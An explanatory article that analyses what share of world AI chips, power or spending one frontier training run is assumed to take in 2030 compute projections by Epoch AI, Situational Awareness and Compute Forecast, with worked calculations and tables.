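# The share of AI spending assigned to a single training run in projections of 2030 training compute

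## What is the share of spending assigned to one training run, and why do projections need it?

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that chips perform to produce one AI model. Analysts who project it for 2030 usually start from something larger and better documented, such as the industry's spending on AI, the output of chip factories or the electricity available to data centres. They must then decide what fraction of that total one developer will put into one training run. This fraction is the share assigned to the run, and the projected size of the run is proportional to it.

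There is public information about the totals, because chip makers and utilities announce expansion plans and listed companies report their spending. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, combines earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and press reports to estimate the world's AI chips. Much less is public about how each company divides its compute. For OpenAI, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives only a rough split, in which research and product use each took roughly half of the company's compute in 2025, and research includes much more than one training run.

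Three well-known forecasts each contain such a share, openly or by implication.

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (Sevilla et al., Epoch AI, August 2024) examined whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year given limits on power, chips, data and communication speed. It concluded that a training run of 2e29 operations (a 2 followed by 29 zeros) would likely be feasible by 2030, but left open whether any company would pay for it.

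Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* extrapolates the growth of the largest clusters of training chips to a single cluster costing over $1 trillion around 2030. He argues that an industrial build-out on that scale is coming and that the United States should host the data centres.

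*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) supplied the hardware numbers for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress. It projects the world's chips, who uses them, and a leading company's training runs, but only to December 2027, so any 2030 figure based on it requires extending its projections.

Dean is least confident in his section on how a company divides its compute internally, which he labels "a best guess not an informed forecast". He labels his sections on chip production and on who uses the chips "uncertain but informed".

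### From dollars to FLOP

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. Analysts measure the total computation in a training run in FLOP and the rate of computation in FLOP/s. They usually compare chips with Nvidia's H100, the standard data-centre chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI puts the H100's peak at about 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise. Analysts convert other chips into H100-equivalents (H100e) based on their FLOP/s, so that they can give one total for a mixture of Nvidia, Google and Amazon hardware.

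A training run is the continuous computation that produces one model, but what counts as one run has become less clear. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, once took most of the compute. Developers now add long stages of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to good scores. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, adds that developers train on text that other models generate, and update models so often that a new model is hard to tell from a modified one.

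The size of a training run depends on what is counted as part of it. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's guidelines require developers to add up pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Dean counts pre-training and reinforcement learning as training runs but gives synthetic data a separate line in the company's budget, so the same model would have a larger total under the EU rule. It is hard to compare figures for the size of a run without knowing whether each includes reinforcement learning.

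The spending in these projections is capital expenditure (capex), which is what companies spend in a year on chips, buildings, cooling, networking and power equipment. Situational Awareness estimates that close to half of it goes to things other than chips. Each year's new chips add to those already running, and the total at a given moment is the world stock. Dean assumes that a chip stays useful for roughly four years. In Dean's table, the cost of one H100e falls from $40,000 in 2024 to $15,000 in 2027, so a fixed sum buys about 2.7 times as much computing power three years later.

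One developer can use only part of the stock, which is called its developer share. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but these companies rent some of it to AI developers that own little. For example, Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre and Anthropic as its user. The size of a training run depends on the compute a developer can use, whether or not the developer owns it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* also counts compute by user, so it assigns rented chips to the developer renting them and excludes chips that Google rents to Anthropic from Google DeepMind's total.

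The developer then divides its own part. Some chips do inference, which means running finished models for customers or for the company's internal work. Others run experiments or train smaller models. What is left for the run in question, as a fraction of the developer's compute, is the training fraction. The chips on the run never reach their peak rate, because they sit idle for part of the time while data moves between them; forecasters usually take 30% to 40% of peak, and call this the utilisation. Multiplying everything together gives the size of the run:

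**C = N × d × f × P × u × t**

- C is the training compute of the run, in FLOP.
- N is the world stock, in H100e.
- d is the developer share.
- f is the training fraction.
- P is the peak rate of one H100e, in FLOP/s.
- u is the utilisation.
- t is the length of the run, in seconds.

Suppose, in round numbers, that the world stock is 10 million H100e, one developer can use 10% of it, and 40% of that developer's chips are used to train one model. The training run then has 400,000 H100e. At 1e15 FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, they deliver 1.6e20 FLOP/s in total. Over six months, or about 1.58e7 seconds, the run uses roughly 2.5e27 FLOP.

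A documented run offers some support for the method. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s for 72 days and used about 3.8e25 FLOP. Running at full speed for that long, those chips would have performed about 1e26 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 38%, within the usual range.

The number of chips is known for Llama, so nobody has to guess a developer share, but it isn't known for 2030. Epoch AI expects chip production to yield a stock that could deliver between 2e30 and 4e31 FLOP a year by then. It gives three reasons why no single run will get all of that: each company receives only some of the shipments (d in the formula), it sets chips aside for inference and experiments (f), and runs last less than a year (t). The world stock follows from factory output, and peak rate and utilisation are engineering quantities with a track record. The developer share and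 the training fraction are much harder to extrapolate because they depend on how many serious competitors there are in 2030 and what they want their chips for.

### One run, three percentages

"Share" has no agreed meaning in these projections. In the example, the run's share of the industry is 4%, 2% or 8%, depending on which numerator and denominator the analyst uses.

| Measure | Calculation for the example | Result |
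|---|---|---|
| Run share | 400,000 H100e out of 10 million | 4% |
| Year share | 2.5e27 FLOP out of 1.26e29 | 2% |
| Cluster ratio | $16 billion out of $200 billion | 8% |

The run share is the developer share times the training fraction, here 10% times 40%, or 4%. It is the part of the world stock that the run occupies while it lasts, and does not measure how long the run lasts.

The year share does include time, because it divides the run's FLOP by the FLOP that the whole world stock could deliver in a year. A six-month run therefore has a year share of half its run share, and a three-month run a quarter. Precision and utilisation cancel out only if the same values are used for the run and the stock. An analyst who counts the run at the 8-bit rate and the stock at the 16-bit rate will get 4% for the example instead of 2%, even though the run and the chips are the same.

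The cluster ratio divides the dollar cost of building a cluster, the connected group of chips on which a run takes place, by the industry's AI capex in the same year. Calculating it for the example requires assuming that each H100e costs $40,000, including its share of the building and power supply, and that the industry bought half of its 10 million H100e this year. The cluster then costs $16 billion and capex is $200 billion, so the ratio is 8%.

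The cluster ratio is twice the run share in this case because a year's purchases are half of the stock. In general, if every H100e costs the same, the cluster ratio equals the run share times a multiplier, which is the stock divided by the year's purchases. Recent growth has been somewhat faster than in the example. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025, so two thirds of the chips at the end of that year were new and the multiplier was about 1.5. Dean's table puts each year's production from 2024 to 2027 at about 60% of the closing stock, for a multiplier near 1.7. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and steady growth at that rate would also put a year's production at 60% of the closing stock.

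A cluster ratio of 6% or 7% and a run share of 4% can therefore describe the same run. The gap would widen if the boom slowed. If purchases fell to a quarter of the stock, the multiplier would be 4 and the cluster ratio would rise to 16%, even though the developer was still using the same share of the world's chips.

Because the stock of chips grows quickly, a run's share also depends on when the stock is measured. With half of the chips bought this year, the stock grew from 5 million H100e in January to 10 million in December, so the example's 400,000 chips are 8% of the January stock but 4% of the December stock. Two forecasts based on the same chip counts can therefore differ by a factor of two if one uses the stock at the start of training and the other uses the stock at the end of the year.

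Some forecasters apply the share to electricity instead of spending. Epoch AI applies a fraction to the world's chips in one part of its analysis and to the power of AI data centres in the United States in another. A given percentage of that American power supports less computing than the same percentage of the world's chips.

### Buying the cluster and occupying it

The cluster ratio assigns the cost of a whole cluster to one training run. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the ratio is used for. Estimates of the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, show how much the two ways of counting differ.

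Situational Awareness notes that people often give about $100 million, roughly the price of renting the chips for three months, and calls this a mistake. It estimates the cluster's cost at about $500 million, using two calculations. The first assumes 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips at $1 an hour each for two to three years. The second assumes the equivalent of 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each, with chips making up half of the total cost. Aschenbrenner argues that nobody can rent one of the largest clusters in the world for just three months. Someone has to build it first, and the developer also needs it for failed runs, preliminary experiments and other models.

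This argument seems right about financing, because a company that cannot raise the money for the cluster cannot do the run, however little the months of use would cost. But the purchase price is a poor measure of what one run consumes, since the same $500 million also pays for the computing in all those other uses.

In the worked example, if the $16 billion of hardware and buildings lasts four years, six months of use costs about $2 billion, before electricity and staff. That is 1% of the year's $200 billion capex, an eighth of the cluster ratio. The true figure is probably a little lower, because buildings last longer than chips. When a run is said to "cost" some percentage of AI spending, readers need to know whether that means the price of buying the cluster or of using it for the run.

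Half as many chips working for twice as long do the same amount of computing, so a longer training run needs less hardware. Epoch AI calculates that a 2e29 FLOP run needs about 30 million H100e for three months, at a hardware cost of around $200 billion, and that doubling the duration would roughly halve that cost. The longer run would also have half the run share and half the cluster ratio, but its year share and the cost of its chip-hours would not change.

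## What share does Epoch AI's 2030 analysis assume?

Epoch AI's 2024 report assumes that one company can put 26% of the available AI chips into its largest training run, with an 80% confidence interval of 16% to 40%. The 26% is the product of two estimates: the company with the most chips has about 33% of the world's total (d in the formula for the size of a run), and 80% of that company's chips go to training (f).

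The 33% comes from a count of chips at the beginning of 2024. The 80% has much weaker support, since it comes from a short theoretical argument about how a company should divide its compute.

### Counting the chips

In Appendix B of the report, Epoch AI estimated how many H100e each of four large companies had at the start of 2024, measured at 16-bit precision. It relied on the analyst firms Omdia and TechInsights, and on what the companies had announced or reportedly planned.

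| Company | H100e at the start of 2024 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 400,000 to 1.4 million | TechInsights' estimates of shipments of Google's own chips |
| Microsoft | 150,000 to 600,000 | 150,000 H100s bought by the end of 2023, and a reported plan to triple its stock of chips |
| Meta | 150,000 to 600,000 | 150,000 H100s bought by the end of 2023, and a plan for 600,000 H100e by the end of 2024 |
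| Amazon | Probably no more than Google | 50,000 H100s, and clusters of its own Trainium chips that were only just starting up |

These ranges are wide. Meta's runs from the H100s it had already bought to the stock it hoped to have a year later. Microsoft reportedly planned to triple its stock to 1.8 million chips, which implies that it had 600,000. Many of those were older models, so Epoch AI counts all 600,000 as around 300,000 H100e. The upper end of Microsoft's range allows for H100s that arrived in early 2024.

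Google trains its main models on chips of its own design, called TPUs. TechInsights estimated that 1.5 million shipped in 2022 and 2 million in 2023. Most were probably fifth-generation TPUs, which come in a more efficient version and a more powerful one. Epoch AI knew so little about the mix that it assumed the powerful version could be anywhere from 10% to 90% of the total. The 33% share is based on Google, the company whose chips are the most poorly documented.

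To estimate the world total, Epoch AI added 500,000 to 1.6 million H100s, other GPUs amounting to 200,000 to 1 million H100 equivalents, and Google's TPUs. The low ends sum to 1.1 million H100 equivalents and the high ends to 4.0 million. The report gives a narrower range of 1.5 to 3.5 million, which is reasonable because the three quantities are unlikely to all be at the bottom, or all at the top, of their ranges.

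The geometric midpoint of Google's range is about 750,000 H100e, and that of the total is about 2.3 million. The first is 33% of the second, which matches Epoch AI's best guess for Google's share. Epoch AI's interval for that share is 20% to 50%, and multiplying both ends by 80% gives the final interval of 16% to 40%. The final interval therefore reflects uncertainty about who had how many chips in early 2024, but not about the 80%.

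### Why 80% of the chips go to training

Epoch AI's argument for the 80% has three steps:

1. A company should spend about as much compute on running a model as it spent on training it.
2. It trains a model in one year and runs it in the next, so inference in 2030 takes as much compute as training took in 2029.
3. Training compute grows fourfold a year, so training in 2030 takes four times as much compute as it took in 2029.

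If training took 1 unit of compute in 2029, then in 2030 training takes 4 units and inference takes 1, so training gets 80% of the total.

Appendix B's wording doesn't match this. It assigns "one-quarter of total compute" to inference and "three-quarters" to training, then concludes that training gets 80%. This looks like a slip, because inference is a quarter of *training* compute and a fifth of the total. A note elsewhere in the report repeats the slip. The effect is small, since 33% times 75% is 25%, compared with 26% using the 80% share.

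The one-year delay in step 2 matters much more. Without it, step 1 would give an even split between training and inference, and the share of the world's chips would fall from 26% to about 17%, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. If companies trained and released models faster, so that inference lagged training by six months, training would be twice as large as inference, or 67% of the total. The result also depends on training continuing to grow quickly. If inference matches the previous year's training and training grows by a factor of g each year, training's share of the total is g/(g + 1), so at twofold growth it would again be 67%.

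Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* explains why step 1 might hold. A developer can get better answers by training a model for longer or by letting it do more computation per question, for example by sampling many answers and picking the best. As a rule of thumb, ten times as much training compute lets the developer use a tenth of the inference compute with no loss of quality.

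Suppose that increasing training compute tenfold lets a developer cut inference compute tenfold with no difference to its users. A developer using 1 unit for training and 100 for inference could then switch to 10 units of each, reducing its total from 101 units to 20. Such shifts keep reducing the total until the two amounts are equal. More generally, if β orders of magnitude of extra training compute save α orders of magnitude of inference compute, the total is lowest when training gets α/(α + β) of it. For example, a developer that can cut inference compute a hundredfold by using ten times as much for training should use two thirds of its compute for training.

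This implies only that neither training nor inference should exceed the other by a factor of ten or more, so training's share could be anywhere from roughly 10% to 90%. The argument also depends on developers being able to predict how much people will use their models, and on their still having ways to reduce inference compute by training more. If they run out of such ways while demand keeps rising, inference could take most of the compute.

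In its main text, Epoch AI gives another reason for a high training fraction. A company can "front-load" its capacity by using most of a new cluster to train a model, then switching the same chips to inference. Training might then get "as much as 80%" when a large run starts. That seems more plausible than a permanent four-to-one split, but it makes 80% something like a peak.

Both versions also treat everything a company trains as a single run. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) lists seven uses of compute at a frontier AI company: pre-training, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. The 80% is not reduced to account for experiments or smaller models, which can use a lot of compute. For example, OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, yet Epoch AI estimates that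 GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

### From 26% to gigawatts and chips

For electricity, Epoch AI starts with about 40 GW of data-centre capacity in the United States and projects growth of 15% a year, to about 90 GW by 2030. Data centres for other purposes need about 60 GW of that, which leaves 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI assigns 26% of the 30 GW, or about 8 GW, to one company's training run. After allowing for uncertainty about growth rates and current capacity, the range is 2 to 45 GW, enough for runs of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

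A run of 2e29 FLOP needs about 6 GW. Epoch AI gets this by scaling up Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 MW. The 2030 run is about 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expects chips to be 4 times as efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to double efficiency again, and the run to last 3 times as long. Power therefore has to grow about 200-fold. On these central figures, there is enough power for the run if one company can get about 20% of American AI power.

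The 2e29 FLOP figure extends the historical trend by multiplying Llama's 3.8e25 FLOP by 4.1 a year for six years, so it doesn't depend on the share. Epoch AI uses the share to help estimate whether there will be enough power and chips for the trend to continue. Its other two limits, on training data and communication delays, don't involve the share.

In Epoch AI's median projection, one developer could dedicate 100 million H100e to a training run of 9e29 FLOP, with a range of 20 to 400 million H100e. This figure already excludes chips held by other companies and chips set aside for inference. At a 26% share, the world stock would be roughly 385 million H100e.

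Epoch AI uses the figure of 100 million chips both for the number available to one developer in its supply projection and for the worldwide production that the trend requires. The second figure starts from a six-month run of 2e29 FLOP, which needs 16 million H100e. Epoch AI rounds this up to almost 20 million. If a single lab can get at most 20% of production, the world has to make about 100 million. Confusing the two figures gives an error of about a factor of four or five.

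The same 26% share also gives very different run sizes in the power and chip calculations. Under Epoch AI's efficiency assumptions, the 8 GW available to a run limited by American electricity can power about 19 million H100e, which is only 5% of the implied world stock. Epoch AI expects developers to reach the power limit first.

The report isn't consistent about the percentage, either:

| Where it appears | Figure | What it describes |
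|---|---|---|
| Summary | 10% to 40% | Chips or power that a company can muster for a distributed run |
| Power section | 26% | American AI power available to one run |
| Note on power | 16% to 40% | The same, as a range |
| Chip section | 10% to 40% | Data-centre GPUs that one lab owns, before any deduction for inference |
| Chip section | About 20% | Chip production that one lab can obtain |
| Note on 2024 shipments | About a quarter | H100s shipped in 2024 that one lab could use for training |

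Most of these figures are close enough that rounding could explain the differences. But one passage uses 10% to 40% for the share a lab can use for a training run, and another uses it for the share the lab owns. If the lab owns 10% to 40% and trains on 80% of that, the run gets 8% to 32%.

### What is possible and what companies will pay for

None of these percentages is a share of capital expenditure. Epoch AI calculates the cluster's price of around $200 billion separately, assuming that chip performance improves by 44% a year and that the price of a leading chip rises by 10% a year. At those rates, if an H100 costs $30,000, a leading chip six years later would cost about $53,000 and do the work of nine H100s. A cluster of 30 million H100e would need about 3.4 million such chips, which would cost roughly $180 billion.

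Turning that into a cluster ratio would require the industry's total AI capex in 2030, which this calculation doesn't use. Epoch AI says companies might want to spend so much because workers around the world earn about $60 trillion a year, and even a small part of that would justify a huge investment. But it doesn't predict that companies will spend this much.

The 26% is likewise an estimate of the share of chips the best-supplied company could gather for one run. The company might still prefer to use those chips to train several smaller models or sell more inference.

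### Does a share from 2024 apply in 2030?

Appendix B counts chips by owner instead of by user, so it omits OpenAI and Anthropic. Counting this way could overstate or understate the share a developer can use. Google rents some of its chips to other developers, which leaves less for its own models, while a developer that owns very few chips can rent from several owners. Later figures suggest that 33% is high for most developers. Epoch AI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025 (Google is not in that group).

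If the world has 385 million H100e in 2030, the 2.3 million of early 2024 will be less than 1% of them. Almost every chip in the forecast still had to be made and sold when Epoch AI worked out who owned what. The 33% could hold even if another company replaced Google as the leader, but the market would have to stay as concentrated as it was, and data from a single date can't show whether that concentration is stable. The interval of 20% to 50% covers errors in counting the chips of 2024, not changes in the market afterwards.

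### The 2025 report

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, doesn't use the 26% figure because it extrapolates training compute from past runs instead of starting from a stock of chips. Training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010, and extending that trend gives about 1e29 FLOP for the largest models of 2030. Under this forecast, the trend continues even if more of the compute goes to reinforcement learning and other stages after pre-training.

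The cluster would cost about $200 billion, much as in the 2024 report. Epoch AI discusses investment more than it did in that report, arguing that AI developers' revenues could reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 if they keep growing on trend, and that current spending plans are enough to sustain the growth of training until at least 2028. It still regards investment as the largest uncertainty.

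The run would need about 10 GW, compared with 6 GW for a run with twice as much computing in the 2024 report. Shorter runs would explain most of the difference. The 2024 report assumed a run of around seven months, while *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier training has settled at about two months. (A separate Epoch AI analysis puts the economic limit at about nine months.) If the 2024 report's 2e29 FLOP run had to finish in two months, it would need around 20 GW, two thirds of the 30 GW the report projected for all AI data centres in the United States.

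A share does turn up in a footnote, where Epoch AI estimates that a frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI capacity while it is under way. That is a tenth of the 26%. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow 2.3 times a year, more slowly than training compute, so the share would have to rise. How far is hard to say, because the report describes the 2030 run in two ways that don't quite agree:

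- It will have 1,000 times the compute of today's largest models. Capacity would grow about 64-fold in five years, so a run of unchanged length would take up about 39% of it.
- It will use 1e29 FLOP. This is only 200 times the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5e26 FLOP. If the 2.5% applies to a run of that size, the share would rise to about 8%.

The electricity figures imply a share in between. Epoch AI expects AI to use about 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030, an average of 36 GW, and a 10 GW training run would be 28% of that. In a faster-growth case, AI uses about 73 GW and the run's share falls to 14%. Both percentages are probably a little high, because they compare the capacity a run requires with the average power AI uses.

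The 2025 report differs most clearly from the 2024 report in the fraction of compute that goes to training. It finds that inference has received 60% to 80% of compute at large AI developers, which leaves 20% to 40% for training, compared with the 80% assumed in 2024. The evidence is patchy. OpenAI reportedly spent similar amounts on training and inference, and Meta put about 20% of its AI compute into large training clusters but also trained smaller models on the rest. Epoch AI expects training and inference to grow at about the same rate, so the split would stay roughly the same. Replacing the 80% with 20% to 40%, while keeping Google's 33%, would give the largest run a share of 7% to 13%.

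## What share does the trillion-dollar cluster in Situational Awareness imply?

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness doesn't specify the share of AI spending that goes to a single training run, whereas Epoch AI chose a percentage and multiplied by it. The share can be calculated from two tables in *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* by dividing the figures for the largest training cluster by those for the world's AI investment. For 2030, this gives about an eighth in dollars and about a fifth in electricity. Both figures assign the whole cluster to the largest run, and both compare it with what the industry builds in a single year.

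### The two tables

In the first table, Aschenbrenner starts from the GPT-4 cluster, which he counts as 10,000 H100e, and assumes that cluster size grows by half an order of magnitude a year (about 3.2 times a year, or tenfold every two years). He takes that rate from the growth of training compute over the previous decade and a half, which he reviews in the opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*. He allows 1 kW of power per H100e, less than the 1.4 kW that the analyst firm SemiAnalysis gives for an H100 with its cooling, networking and storage, because he expects some gains in efficiency.

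| Year | Largest cluster, in H100e | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

These entries describe hardware, so they don't separate pre-training from later reinforcement learning. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), an Epoch AI analysis, puts GPT-4's training compute at 2.1e25 FLOP. If training runs grow in proportion to clusters, the 2030 run would be 10,000 times larger than GPT-4's, or about 2e29 FLOP, which is also the size of the run in Epoch AI's 2024 report.

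For the second table, Aschenbrenner estimates that the world invested $100 billion to $200 billion in AI in 2024. Nvidia alone was about to reach $100 billion a year in data-centre sales, other companies also make AI chips, and chips account for about half the cost of a data centre. He guesses that investment will roughly double every year.

| Year | World AI investment | H100e shipped | AI power, relative to US electricity production | Wafers, relative to TSMC's leading-edge output in 2024 |
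|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $150 billion | 5 to 10 million | 1% to 2% | 5% to 10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | Tens of millions | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 100 million | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | Many hundreds of millions | 100% | 400% |

TSMC is the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, which it cuts from silicon discs called wafers. The electricity column covers AI worldwide and uses US production only for comparison.

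### Dividing one by the other

For the years before 2030, Situational Awareness gives the cluster's cost too vaguely to imply a single share. "Billions" could mean anything from $1 billion to $10 billion, and each later entry has the same tenfold range.

| Year | Share by dollars, using the full ranges | Share by dollars, using a calculated cluster cost | Share by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.7% to 7% | 3.3% | 1% to 2% |
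| 2026 | 2% to 20% | 5.5% | 4% |
| 2028 | 5% to 50% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 2030 | 12.5% or more | 10.3% | 21% |

The calculated costs start at $5 billion in 2024, for 100,000 H100e at $50,000 each, the price implied by Aschenbrenner's figure of $500 million for the GPT-4 cluster. The cluster's compute then grows tenfold every two years, while FLOP/s per dollar improves by 35% a year, the rate he uses.

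Aschenbrenner is a little more specific about 2028. The chapter puts that year's cluster at "$100B+", which would be at least 5% of investment. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel recorded for the release of the essays, he put a 10 GW cluster at a couple of hundred billion dollars, which would be 10%.

### An eighth or a fifth?

The electricity column seems to be calculated directly from chip shipments. At 1 kW each, 5 to 10 million H100e draw 1% to 2% of average US output, the table's figure for 2024, and 100 million draw about 20%, its figure for 2028. By the same conversion, 100% of US output in 2030 is about 485 GW, or 485 million H100e. The power share is therefore a share of chips, 100 million divided by 485 million, and it leaves out chips from earlier years that would still be running.

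This also means the power share doesn't depend on chip efficiency. Berg and Ho project that 27 million H100e will draw 7.4 GW in 2027, or about 0.27 kW each. At that rate the 2030 cluster would need 27 GW instead of 100 GW, but everyone else's chips would need less power too.

The dollar share is lower than the chip share because the two tables imply different prices. A cluster of 100 million H100e for $1 trillion costs $10,000 per H100e, including buildings and power supply. The industry as a whole pays $16,500 per H100e if $8 trillion buys 485 million. At $16,500 each, the cluster would cost $1.65 trillion, which is consistent with "over $1 trillion", and the dollar share would also be a fifth. If the industry instead paid $10,000, it would get 800 million H100e, which is still many hundreds of millions, and the chip share would be an eighth.

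The share is also uncertain when calculated from wafer capacity. Aschenbrenner assumes 35 H100s per wafer and a TSMC capacity of about 250,000 wafers a month on its two most advanced processes, enough for 105 million H100e a year. Four times that is 420 million, so the cluster's share would be 24%. Including TSMC's older 7-nanometre lines would raise capacity to 400,000 wafers a month and lower the share to 15%.

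This reflects a bigger inconsistency between the two tables. The first relies on chips getting steadily cheaper, but in the second an H100e costs about $20,000 in both 2024 and 2028. If the whole industry got the same 35% yearly improvement from 2024, $8 trillion in 2030 would buy about 2.4 billion H100e, and the cluster would be only 4% of them.

An eighth is probably the fairest single reading, since Aschenbrenner gives both dollar amounts himself, but it assigns the cluster's full cost to one year. If that cost were spread evenly over 2029 and 2030, when the industry would invest about $12 trillion in total, the share would be 8%.

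### Why the share rises

Aschenbrenner contrasts growth of 3x a year in the compute of the largest clusters with growth of 2x a year in dollars invested. Because one rate is for compute and the other is for spending, dividing them doesn't give the growth in the cluster's share of spending. That calculation would have the share growing by half every year, or about elevenfold between 2024 and 2030.

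The gap is much smaller in dollars. If compute grows 3.2-fold a year and each dollar buys 35% more of it each year, the cluster's cost grows about 2.3-fold a year. If investment doubles each year, the cluster's share of it rises by about 17% a year, or 2.6-fold over six years. The calculated shares above rise threefold because investment in the table grows slightly more slowly than that. If the cluster's compute grew 3-fold a year instead, its share would rise by only 11% a year. With 3.2-fold growth, the share wouldn't rise at all if FLOP/s per dollar improved by 58% a year.

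The power share rises more than tenfold because the chip price in the second table stays nearly constant. Shipments therefore roughly double along with investment, while the cluster's chip count grows by a factor of 3.2 a year.

Aschenbrenner expects the share to rise. In a footnote to his investment forecast, he says the largest cluster will probably take a larger fraction of global GPU production than it does today, for instance because the industry consolidates to a few leading labs. He gives no number, and neither table's arithmetic factors in consolidation.

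### Does $500 million grow into $1 trillion?

According to Aschenbrenner, improvements in compute per dollar of about 35% a year bring the cost of the 2030 cluster to $1 trillion. Without them, a cluster 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would cost $5 trillion. But eight years of 35% gains, from 2022 to 2030, would let each dollar buy 11 times as much compute and reduce the cost to about $450 billion, less than half his figure.

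The start year explains much of the gap. One of Aschenbrenner's estimates of the GPT-4 cluster's cost already uses the price of an H100, so it is more reasonable to count improvements from 2024. Six years of improvement would give a sixfold gain, which puts the cost at about $830 billion. He also expects data centres to become more expensive as developers have to build their own power supply. He estimates that 100 GW of gas-fired plants would cost about $100 billion, which would bring the total to $930 billion.

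The gap would also close if chip performance per dollar improved more slowly than the 30% a year that Berg and Ho assume. Aschenbrenner cites Epoch AI data in which the best AI chips improved less than tenfold per dollar over a decade, or under 26% a year, and he expects progress to slow, if anything.

| Yearly improvement | 2022 start: cost and share of $8 trillion | 2024 start: cost and share of $8 trillion |
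|---|---|---|
| 26% | $790 billion, 10% | $1.26 trillion, 16% |
| 30% | $610 billion, 8% | $1.04 trillion, 13% |
| 35% | $450 billion, 6% | $830 billion, 10% |

A trillion dollars is a reasonable round number, but 35% is on the optimistic side of the evidence in *Situational Awareness*. The choice of rate and start year can change the share by almost a factor of three. *Situational Awareness* calls its figures very rough and says that a trillion dollars might buy about three times as much compute as its table shows.

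### Who else needs the chips

The tables have no row for inference or for rival developers, but Aschenbrenner discusses both. He told Patel that the 100 GW was for the training cluster alone and that most GPUs would serve inference once there were products to run. A footnote in Situational Awareness gives the example of Meta, which had only about 45,000 of its 350,000 H100s (13%) in its largest training clusters and used the vast majority for inference. Aschenbrenner thinks Meta probably needs more inference than developers with fewer users, but he expects inference to take up "a strong majority" of every developer's GPUs as AI products grow.

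He also expects that several players could have giant clusters, which is hard to reconcile with the higher readings of the share. Suppose inference takes 60% to 70% of the chips, leaving 30% to 40% for all training and experiments. Two or three clusters would fit in that remainder if each took an eighth of all chips, but only one would fit, plus some smaller rivals, if each took a fifth.

Training and inference may share hardware, though. Aschenbrenner says the trillion-dollar cluster might be used both to train superintelligence and to run it, in which case some of the cluster belongs with the majority of hardware used for inference. He also doesn't estimate how much of the cluster's time would be left for the main training run after experiments and other models, so the tables don't give a training fraction.

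Another chapter, *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, gives a rough figure for the years before 2030. Aschenbrenner expects GPU fleets in the tens of millions by 2027, with training clusters equivalent to more than 10 million A100s and inference fleets "much larger still". If AI researchers could also train on all the inference GPUs, he thinks they would gain "probably at least 10x more compute". That would make the training cluster at most about a tenth of the combined hardware, close to the 10% the tables imply for 2028.

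A government project could give one cluster a larger share of chips, because fewer rivals would compete for them. Aschenbrenner suggests that the trillion-dollar cluster may require a national consortium, and he predicts one in *IV. The Project*. He expects the leading American labs to merge their efforts by 2027 or 2028, more or less voluntarily, and Congress to appropriate trillions for chips and power. He wants the project to use every GPU it can find.

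Berg and Ho estimate that consolidating American compute in one organisation would make the largest run 4 to 5 times bigger, if the organisation devoted the same fraction of its compute to that run. Multiplying the eighth by 4 or 5 would probably count the consolidation twice, because the trend already reaches $1 trillion and Aschenbrenner presents the consortium as a way to reach that figure.

### Will there be $8 trillion to divide by?

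Situational Awareness relies largely on AI revenue to argue that the money will be available. It suggests that a company such as Google or Microsoft could earn $100 billion a year from AI by about 2026, and that the big technology companies would then each invest many hundreds of billions. With several companies spending on that scale, total investment would far exceed the cost of any one cluster, but a single company would have difficulty paying for a trillion-dollar cluster alone.

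The historical precedents support a trillion-dollar cluster better than they support $8 trillion of total AI investment in 2030. Aschenbrenner uses them to defend AI investment of $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3% of US GDP, and a single cluster at that price by the end of the decade. British railway investment in the 1840s came to about 40% of the country's GDP, equivalent to $11 trillion in the United States today, but it was spread over ten years. American borrowing in the Second World War was equivalent to over $17 trillion, also over several years. Investing $8 trillion in AI in 2030 would take nearly 30% of today's US GDP in a single year. The closest match on his list is China, which has invested more than 40% of its GDP for two decades, though that figure covers investment of every kind. He adds that $10 trillion a year could become plausible further out if AI raised economic growth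 substantially.

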